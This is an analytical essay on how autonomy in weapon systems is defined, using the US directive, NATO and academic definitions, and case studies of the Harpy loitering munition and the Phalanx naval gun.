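# Dimensions of autonomy in weapon systems: independence from human control, people and organisations as part of the system, and independence among components

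## What autonomy means in a weapon system

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the United States Department of Defense directive that governs how the American armed forces develop and use such weapons, defines the term in nearly these words, and many other governments, humanitarian organisations and scholars use similar definitions. Such weapons are not new. Landmines fit the definition, as do the guns and missiles that have defended ships and bases for decades by shooting down incoming missiles without waiting for an order. At least thirty countries had such defensive systems in service or under development in 2015, according to Williams and Scharre in *Autonomous Systems* (NATO, 2015).

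States have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations talks in Geneva since 2014. A persistent obstacle is that people use the word "autonomous" for very different things, from robot vacuum cleaners to science fiction's killer machines. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) still described the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in the American effort to put artificial intelligence into weapons.

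### One attack, step by step

Armed forces often divide an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. Suppose they want to attack a missile launcher mounted on a truck. To find it, a person or machine has to notice, in hours of drone video, that a shape under some trees might be a launcher. Fixing means establishing what the shape is and exactly where it is. Tracking means following the truck if it drives off. In the targeting step, a commander decides whether to attack, with which weapon, and when. Engaging means firing the weapon and hitting the launcher, and assessing means checking afterwards whether the launcher is out of action or needs a second strike.

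People could do all six steps with binoculars, a radio and a gun, and a machine could in principle do all six too, but in actual attacks people and machines usually share the steps. When a fighter pilot attacks an aircraft too distant to see, sensors and software help detect and identify it, the pilot decides to fire, and the missile homes in by itself. People and machines can also share a single step. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, point out that "find" may mean gathering data, interpreting it or flagging something as hostile, and a machine may do any of these while people do the rest.

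Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on which of its functions is meant. A self-driving car, for example, steers itself, but the passenger chooses the destination. For this reason, Williams and Scharre wanted policymakers to replace "autonomous system" with "system with autonomous functions". The longer phrase is more accurate, but few people use it.

The functions that matter most are selecting and attacking targets, which the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, calls "critical functions". Most definitions of autonomous weapons are based on these. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon under such a definition if a person picks every target. The order in which people and machines act also matters. Lundgren and Wood are much less worried about a machine that tracks a target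 a person has already identified than about one that finds the target and then hands it to a person. A person who identifies the target first forms a view of it before the software takes over, rather than starting from the machine's output.

### What it means to select a target

The Department of Defense defines "target selection" narrowly as identifying an individual target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The group must be discrete, such as one particular formation of tanks, so a model of tank does not qualify. An operator who sends a munition against a tank column she has seen on a screen has therefore selected the target. If she sends the same munition to a valley to attack any tank of a given model it finds there, she has chosen the place, the time and the type of target, but the machine selects the specific target, so the weapon counts as autonomous.

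A semi-autonomous weapon system, by contrast, is intended by its makers and users to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may still track and identify possible targets, draw an operator's attention to them, time the shot and guide the munition, so long as the operator decides which targets to engage.

Whether a weapon is autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on how it is used as well as on its hardware. Some homing missiles switch on their seeker only in flight and then lock on to what the seeker detects. The Department of Defense classes them as semi-autonomous when operators use tactics and procedures that maximise the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets they selected. If one crew fires such a missile knowing that a single warship lies ahead, and another fires an identical missile into a busy shipping lane without knowing which ship it will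 hit, only the first crew has clearly selected its target.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another common vocabulary describes a person's role while the machine operates. Scharre, who led the Pentagon working group that drafted the directive's first version in 2012, explains it in his chapter of the NATO volume. With a human in the loop, the machine performs its function for a time, then stops until a person approves the next action. With a human on the loop, the machine keeps running while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene while it runs. The American definition of an autonomous weapon system covers both of the last two arrangements, so a weapon that can select and engage targets without further human input counts as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous, even if a person can override it.

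Labels such as "human out of the loop" apply to one function at a time and do not measure danger. Williams and Scharre observe that a toaster and a mine both run on very simple switches with the human out of the loop. They treat the machine's relation to its operator as only one of three dimensions of autonomy, along with the machine's sophistication and the task it performs.

Having a human "on the loop" does not guarantee that supervision achieves much. Militaries automated their defences against missiles and rockets because such attacks leave people too little time to respond. A supervisor can hardly veto one shot at a missile that arrives within seconds, so her main power is probably to decide when to switch the system on and to switch it off once something has gone wrong. That power is still useful. Operators generally sit on the same ship or base as the weapon and can cut it off by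 hand, even after a software fault or a cyber attack. The Department of Defense also requires the systems it calls operator-supervised to be designed so that operators can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. Evidence is needed to show whether a given operator could do so in a given attack.

### The autonomy of machines and the autonomy of persons

Autonomy originally meant self-government, as in towns and provinces. In moral philosophy, a person is autonomous if she acts on principles she has chosen. Engineers mean much less by the word. They call a machine autonomous in a task if it carries out the task without anybody directing it at that moment. Lundgren and Wood, drawing partly on the ethicist Heather Roff, describe this as the difference between making choices and executing processes. A landmine is autonomous in the engineering sense because it executes a process with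 nobody directing it, but nobody would blame it for the result.

The two meanings need to be kept apart because they have different implications for blame. On Lundgren and Wood's account, an agent in the full sense can take responsibility for its choices and be fairly blamed for them. If a weapon with only machine autonomy hits a bus full of civilians, its independence in the task is no reason to blame the weapon. Investigators have to look to the people who built, bought, approved and deployed it. Some writers use "autonomous" more strictly than the Americans do, applying it only to systems with a measure of self-governance, meaning the ability to set their own goals and strategy.

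Lundgren and Wood are not entirely consistent about autonomy. They recommend treating it as a sliding scale, with simple automatic devices at one end and moral agents at the other, but they also hold that machines never make decisions in any morally relevant sense. If the second claim is right, a machine cannot become a moral agent by moving along the scale. The scale is useful for comparing machines, but questions of responsibility depend on the difference in kind between machines and moral agents.

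### What belongs to the system

The Predator, an American drone, has nobody on board, but it has an operator and a large ground crew. Williams and Scharre therefore describe the platform as unmanned but the system as manned. This is an example of a socio-technical system, in which people, technology and organisations work together towards a goal and the results depend on how they relate to one another. A tired crew, a poorer video link or a new rule about who may approve a strike may change the results even if the aircraft stays the same. Mitt Regan's *Military AI as Sociotechnical Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) extends the system over time to include the people who decided to develop the technology, those who tested it, and those who review its performance after use and apply what they learn to the next version.

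Whether a weapon system is autonomous can depend on where its boundary is drawn. Williams and Scharre list a series of nested systems that runs from a microchip through a flight-control system, an aircraft and an aircraft with its ground control to the defences of a whole country. A munition that picks its own target is autonomous if the system is only the munition, but the system includes human control if it also takes in the crew and the command that set the mission. The NATO volume accordingly holds that no defence system is completely autonomous, and it treats greater autonomy as a transfer of control from one part of a system to another. NATO's official glossary also lists personnel among the things that may make up a weapon system. The American definition of autonomy, by contrast, refers to intervention "by an operator", which in effect treats the operator as somebody outside the machine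 who may or may not step in.

An investigator who draws a narrow boundary around the weapon system may overlook the training, orders and design choices that shaped what the machine did. But if the boundary includes every commander and engineer, all weapons look controlled by humans, even a machine that chose its own target. A discussion of autonomy should therefore start by stating the boundary.

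### Independent of what?

Much confusion comes from using "independence" for three separate relations. Most discussion concerns the machine's independence from its operator, meaning its ability to carry out a function without human input while the function is under way. The terms "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe only this relation.

Whether the operator's judgement is independent of the machine's output is a separate question. An approval is meaningful only if different information could have led the person to a different conclusion. Regan discusses Israel's operations in Gaza, where software generated lists of possible targets and people decided whether to strike. Some observers argued that orders to hit as many targets as possible, as fast as possible, left those people less able to weigh everything they knew, and that they may have come to treat the software's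 identification as sufficient. The tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking is called automation bias. Such an arrangement does not meet the American definition of an autonomous weapon, because a person selects each target.

Components can also be independent of one another. A component has this functional independence if its performance does not depend on the working, or the errors, of the components around it. Suppose that a radar detects an object and a camera confirms that it is hostile. If the radar directed the camera to the object and the recognition software started from the radar's classification, an error in the radar can carry over into the camera's result, and the confirmation adds little evidence.

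A weapon can have any of these kinds of autonomy without the others. For example, a coastal battery may fire with no human input but be unable to detect targets if a radar thirty kilometres away fails. It is independent of its operator but depends on another component. In a different system, the machine may have to wait for an officer to approve every entry on a list produced by software. If she gives each entry only a few seconds' glance, her decisions still depend on the software. The phrase "a human in the loop" therefore establishes only whether the machine has to wait for a person.

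### Human control, and what a definition covers

Meaningful human control is a contested term for the standard that people must have enough knowledge, time and power over a use of force to be accountable for it. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2015) divides the standard into three components. First, operators make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that the action is lawful. Third, the weapon's design and testing, together with the operators' training, make effective control possible, so part of the standard has to be met years before any attack. How much knowledge or time is enough remains open. Roff has called the term a political concept, meant to bring states to the negotiating table, and the United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels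 of human judgment over the use of force".

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons a rule covers. The broad definition includes missiles that home in on radar signals, missile-defence systems and landmines, many of which have been in service for decades. Without exceptions, a ban using this definition would require armies to give up equipment they already rely on. The Department of Defense uses the broad wording but excludes mines from its directive in a separate clause. A more demanding definition covers fewer weapons. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand a commander's higher-level intent, so it could then declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

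## A loitering munition and the three dimensions of autonomy

The Harpy is an unmanned Israeli aircraft with a built-in warhead, designed to find and destroy enemy air-defence radars. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that flies over an area searching for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) found no other loitering munition in service when they wrote *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The United States had a loitering anti-ship missile in the 1980s but withdrew it in the 1990s, and it never fielded two later designs, one for attacking radars and one for attacking tanks.

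Loitering munitions have since become common. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes 24 of them. Manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as requiring a person's approval for each strike, but the Harpy is still a standard example of one that does not. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American policy group ARI, counts Harpy-class munitions among the weapons already in service that can select and engage targets without a person triggering each shot.

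### How the Harpy attacks

A crew launches the Harpy from a canister on a truck or a ship. It weighs 114 kilograms and has a wingspan of 2.41 metres, according to Watts and Bode. Before launch the crew sets a search area, and the weapon's software holds the radio frequencies of the radars it is to attack. The Harpy flies to the area by itself, following a stored route or satellite coordinates, and then flies a search pattern. Its seeker is a radio receiver that picks up radar signals, and it carries no camera. The software compares each signal with the stored frequencies. When one matches, the Harpy homes in on the source and dives into it.

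If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy can break off its attack and resume searching (Bode and Watts, 2023, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*). The enemy crew can therefore stop a dive by switching off its radar, but the crew that launched the basic Harpy has no way to stop it. The newer Harpy NG can also carry instructions to attack a secondary target, or crash in a place its operators chose beforehand, if it fails to find its first target.

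The Harpy can search for hours, though published figures for its endurance differ. Scharre and Horowitz give a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, which means at least 2.7 hours in the air. Watts and Bode, relying on the manufacturer, give 200 kilometres and nine hours. The figures may refer to different versions, or to different kinds of range, since Bode and Watts describe the 200 kilometres as the distance over which the weapon can communicate.

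At launch, the operator knows what type of object the Harpy will hit, roughly where, and within a period of some hours. She does not know which radar it will hit, exactly where that radar is, or what is next to it. The manufacturer, IAI (Israel Aerospace Industries), presents this as an advantage because crews can launch the Harpy without prior intelligence on the target's location. Crews can also launch several at once to cover one area, according to *Harpy lethal UAV*, an entry in Military Periscope's weapons database.

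IAI developed a data link for the Harpy in the early 2000s so that people could designate targets from a distance. Bode and Watts report that it remains unclear whether any armed force has ever fielded the Harpy in its autonomous mode. The rest of this section discusses the Harpy as its makers designed it to work without that link.

### Relationship, complexity and task

The brochure *HARPY* (IAI, 2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous and independent". Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, argues that "full autonomy" is a meaningless term, because people always choose the mission and set the limits within which a machine operates. He had proposed more exact terms in 2014, and developed them the next year with the political scientist Horowitz. Scharre and Horowitz describe three dimensions along which a machine can vary, rather than ranking machines by "levels of autonomy"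 as other writers had tried to do. Those writers' levels rarely matched one another.

The human-machine relationship describes whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. The complexity of the machine ranges from "automatic" devices that respond mechanically, such as a tripwire, through "automated" ones that follow more elaborate rules, such as a programmable thermostat, to machines that learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could predict by reading their code. Some writers reserve "autonomous" for this last group. Scharre and Horowitz acknowledge that there are no clear boundaries between these degrees of complexity.

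The remaining dimension is the type of decision that people automate, such as choosing a target or steering the munition. In *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), a talk in Geneva, the speaker from CNAS, the think tank that published the paper, called this the most important of the three. On this view, autonomous weapons would differ from existing ones in the task they perform and would not need to be more intelligent.

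The table applies the scheme to four weapons. Its entries for the relationship concern the choice of target only.

| Weapon | Human-machine relationship | Complexity of the machine | What people leave to the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine | Out of the loop once armed | Automatic: a simple switch | When to explode, and therefore whom or what it hits |
| Homing missile | In the loop: a person picks the target before launch | Automated: a seeker follows rules | Steering to the chosen target |
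| Remotely piloted drone | In the loop throughout | Automated for some flying, such as take-off and landing | No choice of target |
| Harpy | Out of the loop after launch | Automated: the seeker may be no more advanced than a missile's | Which radar in the area to attack, and when |

The four weapons in these rows cannot be ranked on a single scale from less to more autonomous. The mine is the simplest machine, yet it explodes without anyone's approval. The missile and the Harpy may be equally complex, but they differ in who or what chooses the target.

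The table also shows a weakness in the scheme. The type of task is not a spectrum, although Scharre and Horowitz describe it as one of three on which autonomy lies. Steering and choosing a target differ in kind, not degree. The human-machine relationship also changes with the task. For example, a pilot is in the loop when she picks the missile's target and out of it while the missile steers. The speaker in Geneva came close to this point when he or she recommended asking, for each task, whether a person does it, a machine does it under supervision, or a machine does it with no possibility of intervention. The scheme is clearer as a list of tasks, each with its own human-machine relationship and degree of complexity.

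### Whether the dimensions are independent

Scharre and Horowitz claim that the three dimensions are independent, and they are right that the concepts are distinct. We cannot infer from a machine's simplicity whether a person supervises it, as the mine and a household thermostat both show, and engineers can make a missile's seeker more sophisticated without letting it choose the target. But distinct properties can still affect each other, as a car's weight and fuel consumption do.

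Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave a reason to expect such an effect in a 2013 report that Scharre and Horowitz quote in an appendix. He wrote that a supervisor may have the formal power to override a robot, but the robot's processing can take nanoseconds, and she may have no practical access to the information behind it. Heyns concluded that such a supervisor is in fact out of the loop. Only his point about information depends on complexity, since a very simple device can also act too fast for anyone to stop it. The more signals and rules a machine combines, the harder it is for a person to see why it has marked an object as hostile, and so to notice that it is wrong. In *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, Scharre accepts that operators of automated air defences may not know of a malfunction until the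 system has already attacked something it should not have.

Research on automation outside the military points to the same conclusion. *Bounded Autonomy*, by the human-factors researcher Schraagen, draws on Mica Endsley's automation conundrum, which holds that the better automation works, the less able people are to take over when they have to. People who seldom do a task by hand also lose the skill. This finding is about performance rather than complexity, and a complex machine may perform badly. But engineers usually add complexity to improve performance, so the two will often increase together.

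Added complexity can also strengthen human control. The Harop, which IAI developed from the Harpy, is more complex than its predecessor and gives its operator more control. It carries a camera and a satellite link, and FlightGlobal reports that an operator can use them to select targets throughout its six-hour flight. The smaller Mini Harpy combines the Harpy's and the Harop's types of sensor, according to IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025). On its product page, IAI offers buyers a choice between fully autonomous operation and operation with a person in the loop, so the airframe's complexity does not determine how much control the operator has.

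Greater complexity can weaken supervision even when the formal relationship between operator and weapon stays the same, but the effect depends largely on what the added equipment is for. A camera that shows the operator the target helps her supervise, while software that combines twenty signals into one result may leave her with little to check.

Nobody supervises the Harpy after launch, so complexity would affect what the operator can foresee rather than how well she can supervise it. A list of frequencies is easy to understand, and a specialist could use it to say in advance which types of radar will trigger an attack. If engineers replaced the list with software that had learned to recognise radars from examples, the operator would still be out of the loop and the task would be the same, but she would be less able to predict what the weapon would attack. Bode and Watts note that people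 may find it especially hard to anticipate how learning systems will respond to conditions they meet in use.

### One target or a class of targets

The ordinary missile most similar to the Harpy is the American HARM, or high-speed anti-radiation missile, which also homes in on radar signals. In Scharre and Horowitz's comparison of the two, the HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it is in the air for about four and a half minutes. A pilot who fired one without a particular radar in mind would probably waste it, since it has no time to search. Unlike the HARM, the Harpy is useful to somebody who does not already know what they want to hit.

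Homing weapons have worked like the HARM since the Second World War. The German Wren torpedo ran straight for 400 metres, then switched on two underwater microphones to steer towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Submarine crews found a ship and aimed at it before firing, and relied on the microphones to correct the aim rather than to search for a target.

Scharre and Horowitz build their definition on this contrast. They reword the Department of Defense's definition so that a weapon system is autonomous if its users intend it to attack targets when no person has decided on those specific targets. They use "decision" only for people, to avoid suggesting that a missile makes one. They also suggest the plainer terms "self-targeted" and "human-targeted" weapons, which would avoid the word "autonomy".

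Some weapons are hard to classify as semi-autonomous or autonomous. The American sensor fuzed weapon scatters small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each munition uses an infrared sensor to find a vehicle below it. Scharre classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because the pilot chooses the group, though not which munition strikes which vehicle. He adds that if a pilot released it over an area without knowing of any vehicles there, the weapon would be selecting its own targets. An encapsulated torpedo mine waits in the sea until a ship passes, then releases a torpedo that pursues a nearby vessel. Scharre and Horowitz consider it closer to a loitering munition than to an ordinary mine because it does not simply explode in place.

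They also drew the line here because they start from the view that autonomous weapons, with rare exceptions, do not yet exist, and infer that a definition covering many existing weapons is almost certainly wrong. Their distinction may still be a good one, but the scarcity of autonomous weapons under their definition is not evidence for the definition, since they chose it partly to produce that result.

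### How much the search area matters

A weapon that searches a wider area can be expected to find more radars that match its stored frequencies but that the operator does not have in mind. Suppose, using an invented figure, that a region contains an average of 0.02 such radars per square kilometre, or one for every 50 square kilometres. The expected number of unintended matches is this density multiplied by the area the seeker covers.

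A homing missile whose seeker covers 10 square kilometres has an expected 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 unintended matches in view. If the radars are scattered randomly and independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of at least one unintended match is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%. In roughly four shots out of five, the intended radar is the only one the missile could hit. A loitering munition that searches 500 square kilometres has an expected 0.02 × 500 = 10 unintended matches, and the chance of at least one is above 99.99%.

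The munition can attack only one of the ten matching radars, because it destroys itself in the attack. The crew has therefore left about ten possible outcomes open and cannot tell which will occur.

A longer flight also increases the number of matches, because radars that were silent at launch may start transmitting. Suppose that another 0.01 matching radars per square kilometre start transmitting every hour. Over two hours and 500 square kilometres, this adds 0.01 × 500 × 2 = 10 matches and doubles the total. Over 10 square kilometres and the HARM's four and a half minutes, it adds fewer than 0.01. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons and whose work Bode and Watts cite, similarly concludes that in any given environment, a larger area and a longer duration make a weapon less predictable and so reduce control over it. Proposals for regulating such weapons often limit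 both for this reason.

One could argue from this that area and duration are dimensions of autonomy in their own right. If the missile's search area were widened in small steps with no change to its software, the chance of an unintended match would reach 50% at about 35 square kilometres and 86% at 100. At some point users would start launching the weapon with no particular radar in mind, and it would become autonomous under Scharre and Horowitz's definition although it was no more complex than before. They write that loitering munitions differ technically from guided ones chiefly in flight time and the area they cover, but area is not one of their three dimensions. They mention it near the end of their paper, with mobility, type of target and destructive power, as one of several features that affect how risky a weapon is.

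Long flights alone do not make a weapon more autonomous, since some cruise missiles fly for hours to a fixed point and select nothing on the way. The effect of a large search area also varies, because the number of possible targets depends on the place as much as on the weapon. Over a stretch of sea with one matching radar per 10,000 square kilometres, a search of 500 square kilometres has an expected 0.05 matches, fewer than the missile had in its much smaller view.

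Area and duration therefore seem to be measures of how much target selection people have handed over, rather than a fourth and fifth dimension. Scharre and Horowitz's scheme includes whether the Harpy selects its target, but not whether it selects from two radars or from twenty, which an operator would want to know before launching one.

### Whether programming a class is choosing a target

Schraagen doubts that the distinction between specific targets and classes of targets is very useful. He points out that missiles and loitering munitions both attack whatever fits parameters that people have set. The Department of Defense uses "target selection" to mean what happens after somebody has activated the weapon, but the phrase can also mean specifying, during development and programming, what the weapon will treat as a target. In this second sense people select the Harpy's targets, and Schraagen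 draws the uneasy conclusion that even loitering munitions are under human control and cannot count as autonomous. He holds that they differ from guided missiles in degree and not in kind, and he prefers to describe all current weapons as having "bounded autonomy", or independence within limits that people have set beforehand.

Part of the answer is in Scharre's 2014 article. He grants that the Harpy's seeker may work just like a homing missile's, and says the difference lies in the weapon's intended use and in what the operator decides at launch. A pilot who fires at one radar is deciding whether to destroy that particular object. She can ask whether it belongs to the enemy, whether it stands beside a clinic, and whether destroying it is worth the harm to people nearby. A programmer who enters a band of frequencies also makes a decision, but cannot ask these questions about a radar that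 nobody has found yet.

Choosing a specific target gives a person the chance to find out about it, but does not ensure that they have done so. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who fires a radar-seeking missile at what she believes is a legitimate target. The speaker points out that the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital.

Schraagen is right that there is no sharp break. In the calculation above, the chance of an unintended match rises smoothly with the area. But a difference of degree can be large enough to justify different treatment, and here the number of possible wrong targets rises fiftyfold, from 0.2 to 10. His sense of "selection" is also too broad. The designer of a land mine sets the pressure that triggers it, so in that sense people select the mine's targets too, and no machine that people have programmed could ever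 select a target. A commander choosing between a HARM and a Harpy needs a word for the difference between them, and "selection" used this broadly doesn't distinguish them.

Schraagen answers by comparing a definition restricted to the phase after activation to blaming a nurse for a medication error caused by the way a hospital organised its work. That is a sound warning about responsibility, but a definition of target selection does not have to assign blame. Investigators can accept that the Harpy selects the radar after launch and still ask who drew the search area, who chose the frequencies, and who approved the launch knowing so little about what was in the area.

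## A naval gun under four definitions of autonomy

The Phalanx is a close-in weapon system, a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against incoming missiles. It dates from the 1970s, works without artificial intelligence, and stays on the ship with its operators, whereas the Harpy flies away from the people who launched it. Schraagen tests close-in weapon systems against four definitions of autonomy and gets conflicting results, partly because the definitions differ and partly because of how he interprets one of them.

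### How the gun works

An operator activates the gun and sets limits on what it will treat as a threat, such as a minimum and maximum speed and a range of angles of approach. The gun's radar then searches for objects, and its software compares each one with those limits. When an object is within the limits, the gun tracks it, aims and fires with no further action by the operator. The operator can watch and override the gun, and the crew can physically disable it if it stops responding to commands.

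The gun has to track its target because shells take time to arrive. Suppose a missile flies at 300 metres per second and a shell at 1,000. In the second that the shell needs to cover a kilometre, the missile moves 300 metres. The gun must therefore aim where the missile will be, which requires continuously estimating the missile's position and speed. If the radar first detects the missile six kilometres away, the crew has 20 seconds before it hits the ship.

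The limits describe how an object moves, so they cannot distinguish enemies from friends. If the minimum speed were 200 metres per second, for example, the gun would not fire at a helicopter but could fire at a friendly jet flying towards the ship at 250 metres per second. Schraagen notes that such guns destroy friendly targets that match their criteria.

### Four definitions, two clear disagreements

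The first definition comes from the 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The second is the entry for "autonomy" in NATO's terminology database. Taddeo and Blanchard (2022) proposed the third in *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, after reviewing twelve definitions from states and international organisations. The fourth comes from a 2018 framework by the human-factors researcher Kaber, which covers autonomous and automated agents in general rather than weapons in particular.

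| Definition | What the system must be able to do | Schraagen's verdict on the gun | Verdict on a close reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive | Select and engage targets, once activated, without further intervention by an operator | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| NATO | Function without outside intervention, using acquired knowledge and an evolving situational awareness | Autonomous if the last two phrases have a modest meaning | The same |
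| Taddeo and Blanchard | Change its own internal states without another agent's direct intervention | Not autonomous | Autonomous |
| Kaber | Survive in its environment, work independently and govern itself | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |

### "Once activated" and "without outside intervention"

The gun is autonomous under the American definition because, once activated, it picks out a specific missile and fires at it. The words "once activated" mean that what people do beforehand, including setting the limits on speed and angle, does not affect the classification. The operator's power to override the gun does not stop it from being autonomous either.

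Schraagen imagines two upgrades to the gun. Software that could tell friend from foe would make it more intelligent but hardly more autonomous. If the gun could switch itself on, it would be more autonomous by any definition, but also less predictable and less trusted. Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity and its relationship to the operator as separate dimensions, and the first upgrade adds complexity without changing that relationship. Under the American definition, the gun is already autonomous.

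Even officers have misunderstood the directive. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on American defences against drones, said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. The think tank CSIS replied that he was wrong in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. According to Lawfare, the directive determines which weapons need an extra senior review before development, and does not ban or permit particular types. Supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship against sudden attack are exempt from that review, so calling the Phalanx autonomous has little practical effect. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the department had not yet required any weapon to undergo the review.

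NATO defines autonomy as a system's ability to function in accordance with desired goals, "within parameters established by programming and without outside intervention". Schraagen contrasts this with the American wording, which leaves room for an operator who intervenes. The contrast is weaker than he suggests, because a system can have the ability NATO describes even while an operator stands ready to intervene, just as a child who can cycle unaided keeps that ability while a parent runs alongside. If "without outside intervention" meant that nobody may ever intervene, even switching the gun on might disqualify it, because NATO's definition has no equivalent of "once activated".

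A more serious difficulty is that the system must work from "acquired knowledge" and an "evolving situational awareness", which suggest something closer to a mind. Schraagen suggests a modest reading, in which acquired knowledge means specifications that programmers have entered and situational awareness means a "dynamic model of target features". The gun qualifies on that reading. Taddeo and Blanchard object that the same phrases in NATO's 2020 glossary were too vague, since situational awareness could concern the immediate surroundings or the whole strategic situation. That glossary also defined automated systems separately, as systems that follow predetermined rules to a predictable outcome. The Phalanx fits that definition better than the one for autonomous systems, which "decide" and may act unpredictably.

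Some governments have excluded such guns on other grounds. According to Taddeo and Blanchard's review, Norway in 2017 excluded highly automatic weapons that operate within tight limits of space and time. The Dutch definition of the same year covers only weapons that people deploy knowing that nobody can stop the attack once it has begun, so it excludes a gun with an override.

### What it means to change an internal state

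For Taddeo and Blanchard, an autonomous weapon system must, "at the very minimum", be an artificial agent that can change its own internal states to achieve a goal without another agent's direct intervention. An internal state is the system's configuration at a given moment. The agent "may also" be able to change its transition rules, which determine how it moves from one state to the next. Its users must deploy it to exert physical force, and it must be able to identify, select or attack a target by itself.

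Schraagen rules out close-in weapon systems because, he writes, they can change neither their internal states nor their transition rules. He is probably right about the rules, but a simple tracker shows why he is wrong about the states. Suppose that the tracker stores a missile's distance, 3,000 metres, and its closing speed, 300 metres per second. These two numbers are part of its internal state. For a tenth of a second later, it predicts a distance of

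3,000 − 300 × 0.1 = 2,970 metres.

The radar then measures 2,960 metres, 10 less than predicted. Radar measurements contain errors, so the tracker corrects its distance by only half the difference, to 2,965 metres. An error of 10 metres in a tenth of a second would mean that the missile is 100 metres per second faster than estimated. The tracker adds a tenth of that to its speed estimate, which becomes 310 metres per second. The tracker's state has changed from (3,000, 300) to (2,965, 310) without any intervention by a person or other agent. Its rule, "correct the distance by half and the speed by a tenth", has stayed the same.

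A real gun's tracker may use different arithmetic, but any tracker has to update its estimates. When Schraagen applies NATO's definition, he accepts that the gun has a dynamic model of its target, and a model that changes as the target moves is a changing internal state. Taddeo and Blanchard state that systems with fixed rules and systems that learn can both qualify as autonomous. Their example of an autonomous weapon that does not adapt has a sensor that detects an incoming object and an algorithm that responds by firing at it, which closely matches the Phalanx.

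One could defend his verdict with a stricter test, which Taddeo and Blanchard take from the philosophers Floridi and Sanders. Under this test, an autonomous agent can change its state without directly responding to anything outside it, whereas the tracker responds to radar echoes. But the test is less demanding than it sounds, because the tracker can also update its state without new input. If the next echo fails to arrive, it can still predict the next distance, 2,965 − 31 = 2,934 metres.

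Taddeo and Blanchard add to the confusion by illustrating internal states with a neural network's weights, the numbers that determine how the network responds to an input. Weights normally change only when a network learns, so the example makes a change of state look like learning. They also want a clear, binary threshold for adaptability, which is hard to find even in a tracker. Some trackers reduce the correction from a half to a third as their estimates improve, using a formula that engineers fixed in advance. Whether such a tracker changes its rule depends on whether the rule is taken to be the fraction or the formula that sets it.

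### Whether the definition requires learning

Lundgren and Wood accuse Taddeo and Blanchard of making autonomous weapons illegal by definition. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon. Testers cannot establish this for a weapon that keeps rewriting its own program after they approve it. The Protocol also requires that attacks be directed at a specific military target, which may be impossible with a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict. Lundgren and Wood argue that if every autonomous weapon had to have these abilities, the only reasonable conclusion would be a complete ban.

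Most of this argument fails because, under the definition, an autonomous weapon "may" change its transition rules but does not have to. A weapon that changes only its internal states can be as predictable as the tracker above. The legal problem affects the weapons that learn in use, which are only part of the category.

Other parts of Taddeo and Blanchard's paper, though, support the stronger reading. They fault the American and Red Cross definitions for leaving out the capacity to adapt, and they later summarise their own definition as referring to an agent "endowed with some abilities for changing its transition rules", without the word "may". Lundgren and Wood add that Taddeo and Blanchard's later criticisms of autonomous weapons assume continuous learning. Critics could fairly object to switching from the broad definition to the narrow one mid-argument, but that would be a fault in the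 argument rather than the definition.

Lundgren and Wood also raise a stronger objection. Taddeo and Blanchard's definition refers to the purpose of a deployment, so an armed autonomous drone would stop being an autonomous weapon whenever its users sent it only to observe, and would become one again if they switched it to attack in mid-flight.

### Kaber's high bar and Schraagen's bounded autonomy

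In Kaber's framework, as Schraagen presents it, a system is autonomous in a given context only if it has three properties. Viability is the ability to maintain the basic functions needed to survive there. Independence is the ability to perform without help from other agents. Self-governance is setting one's own goals and strategy, which requires the ability to learn and plan. A machine that lacks self-governance is merely automated. Kaber recognises no intermediate levels and regards "semi-autonomous" as a misnomer.

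Schraagen finds that the gun has the first two properties. Its builders hardened it for use at sea, and it can work without monitoring in the conditions they designed it for. Even these findings depend on where one draws the system's boundary, since the gun needs the ship's electricity and sailors to load its ammunition. The gun clearly lacks self-governance, because it neither learns nor plans and has no influence over the mission. Kaber held in 2018 that no existing machine was self-governing, so no weapon of that time would have met the definition.

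Schraagen is dissatisfied with definitions that set such a high bar for autonomy. A weapon that set its own goals would be too unpredictable for responsible commanders to accept, while a great many existing weapons would count as "highly automated" and be just as lethal. He grants that this result might suit someone who adopts the definition in order to ban whatever meets it. Definitions that set a low bar also trouble him, because people program a weapon's target parameters.

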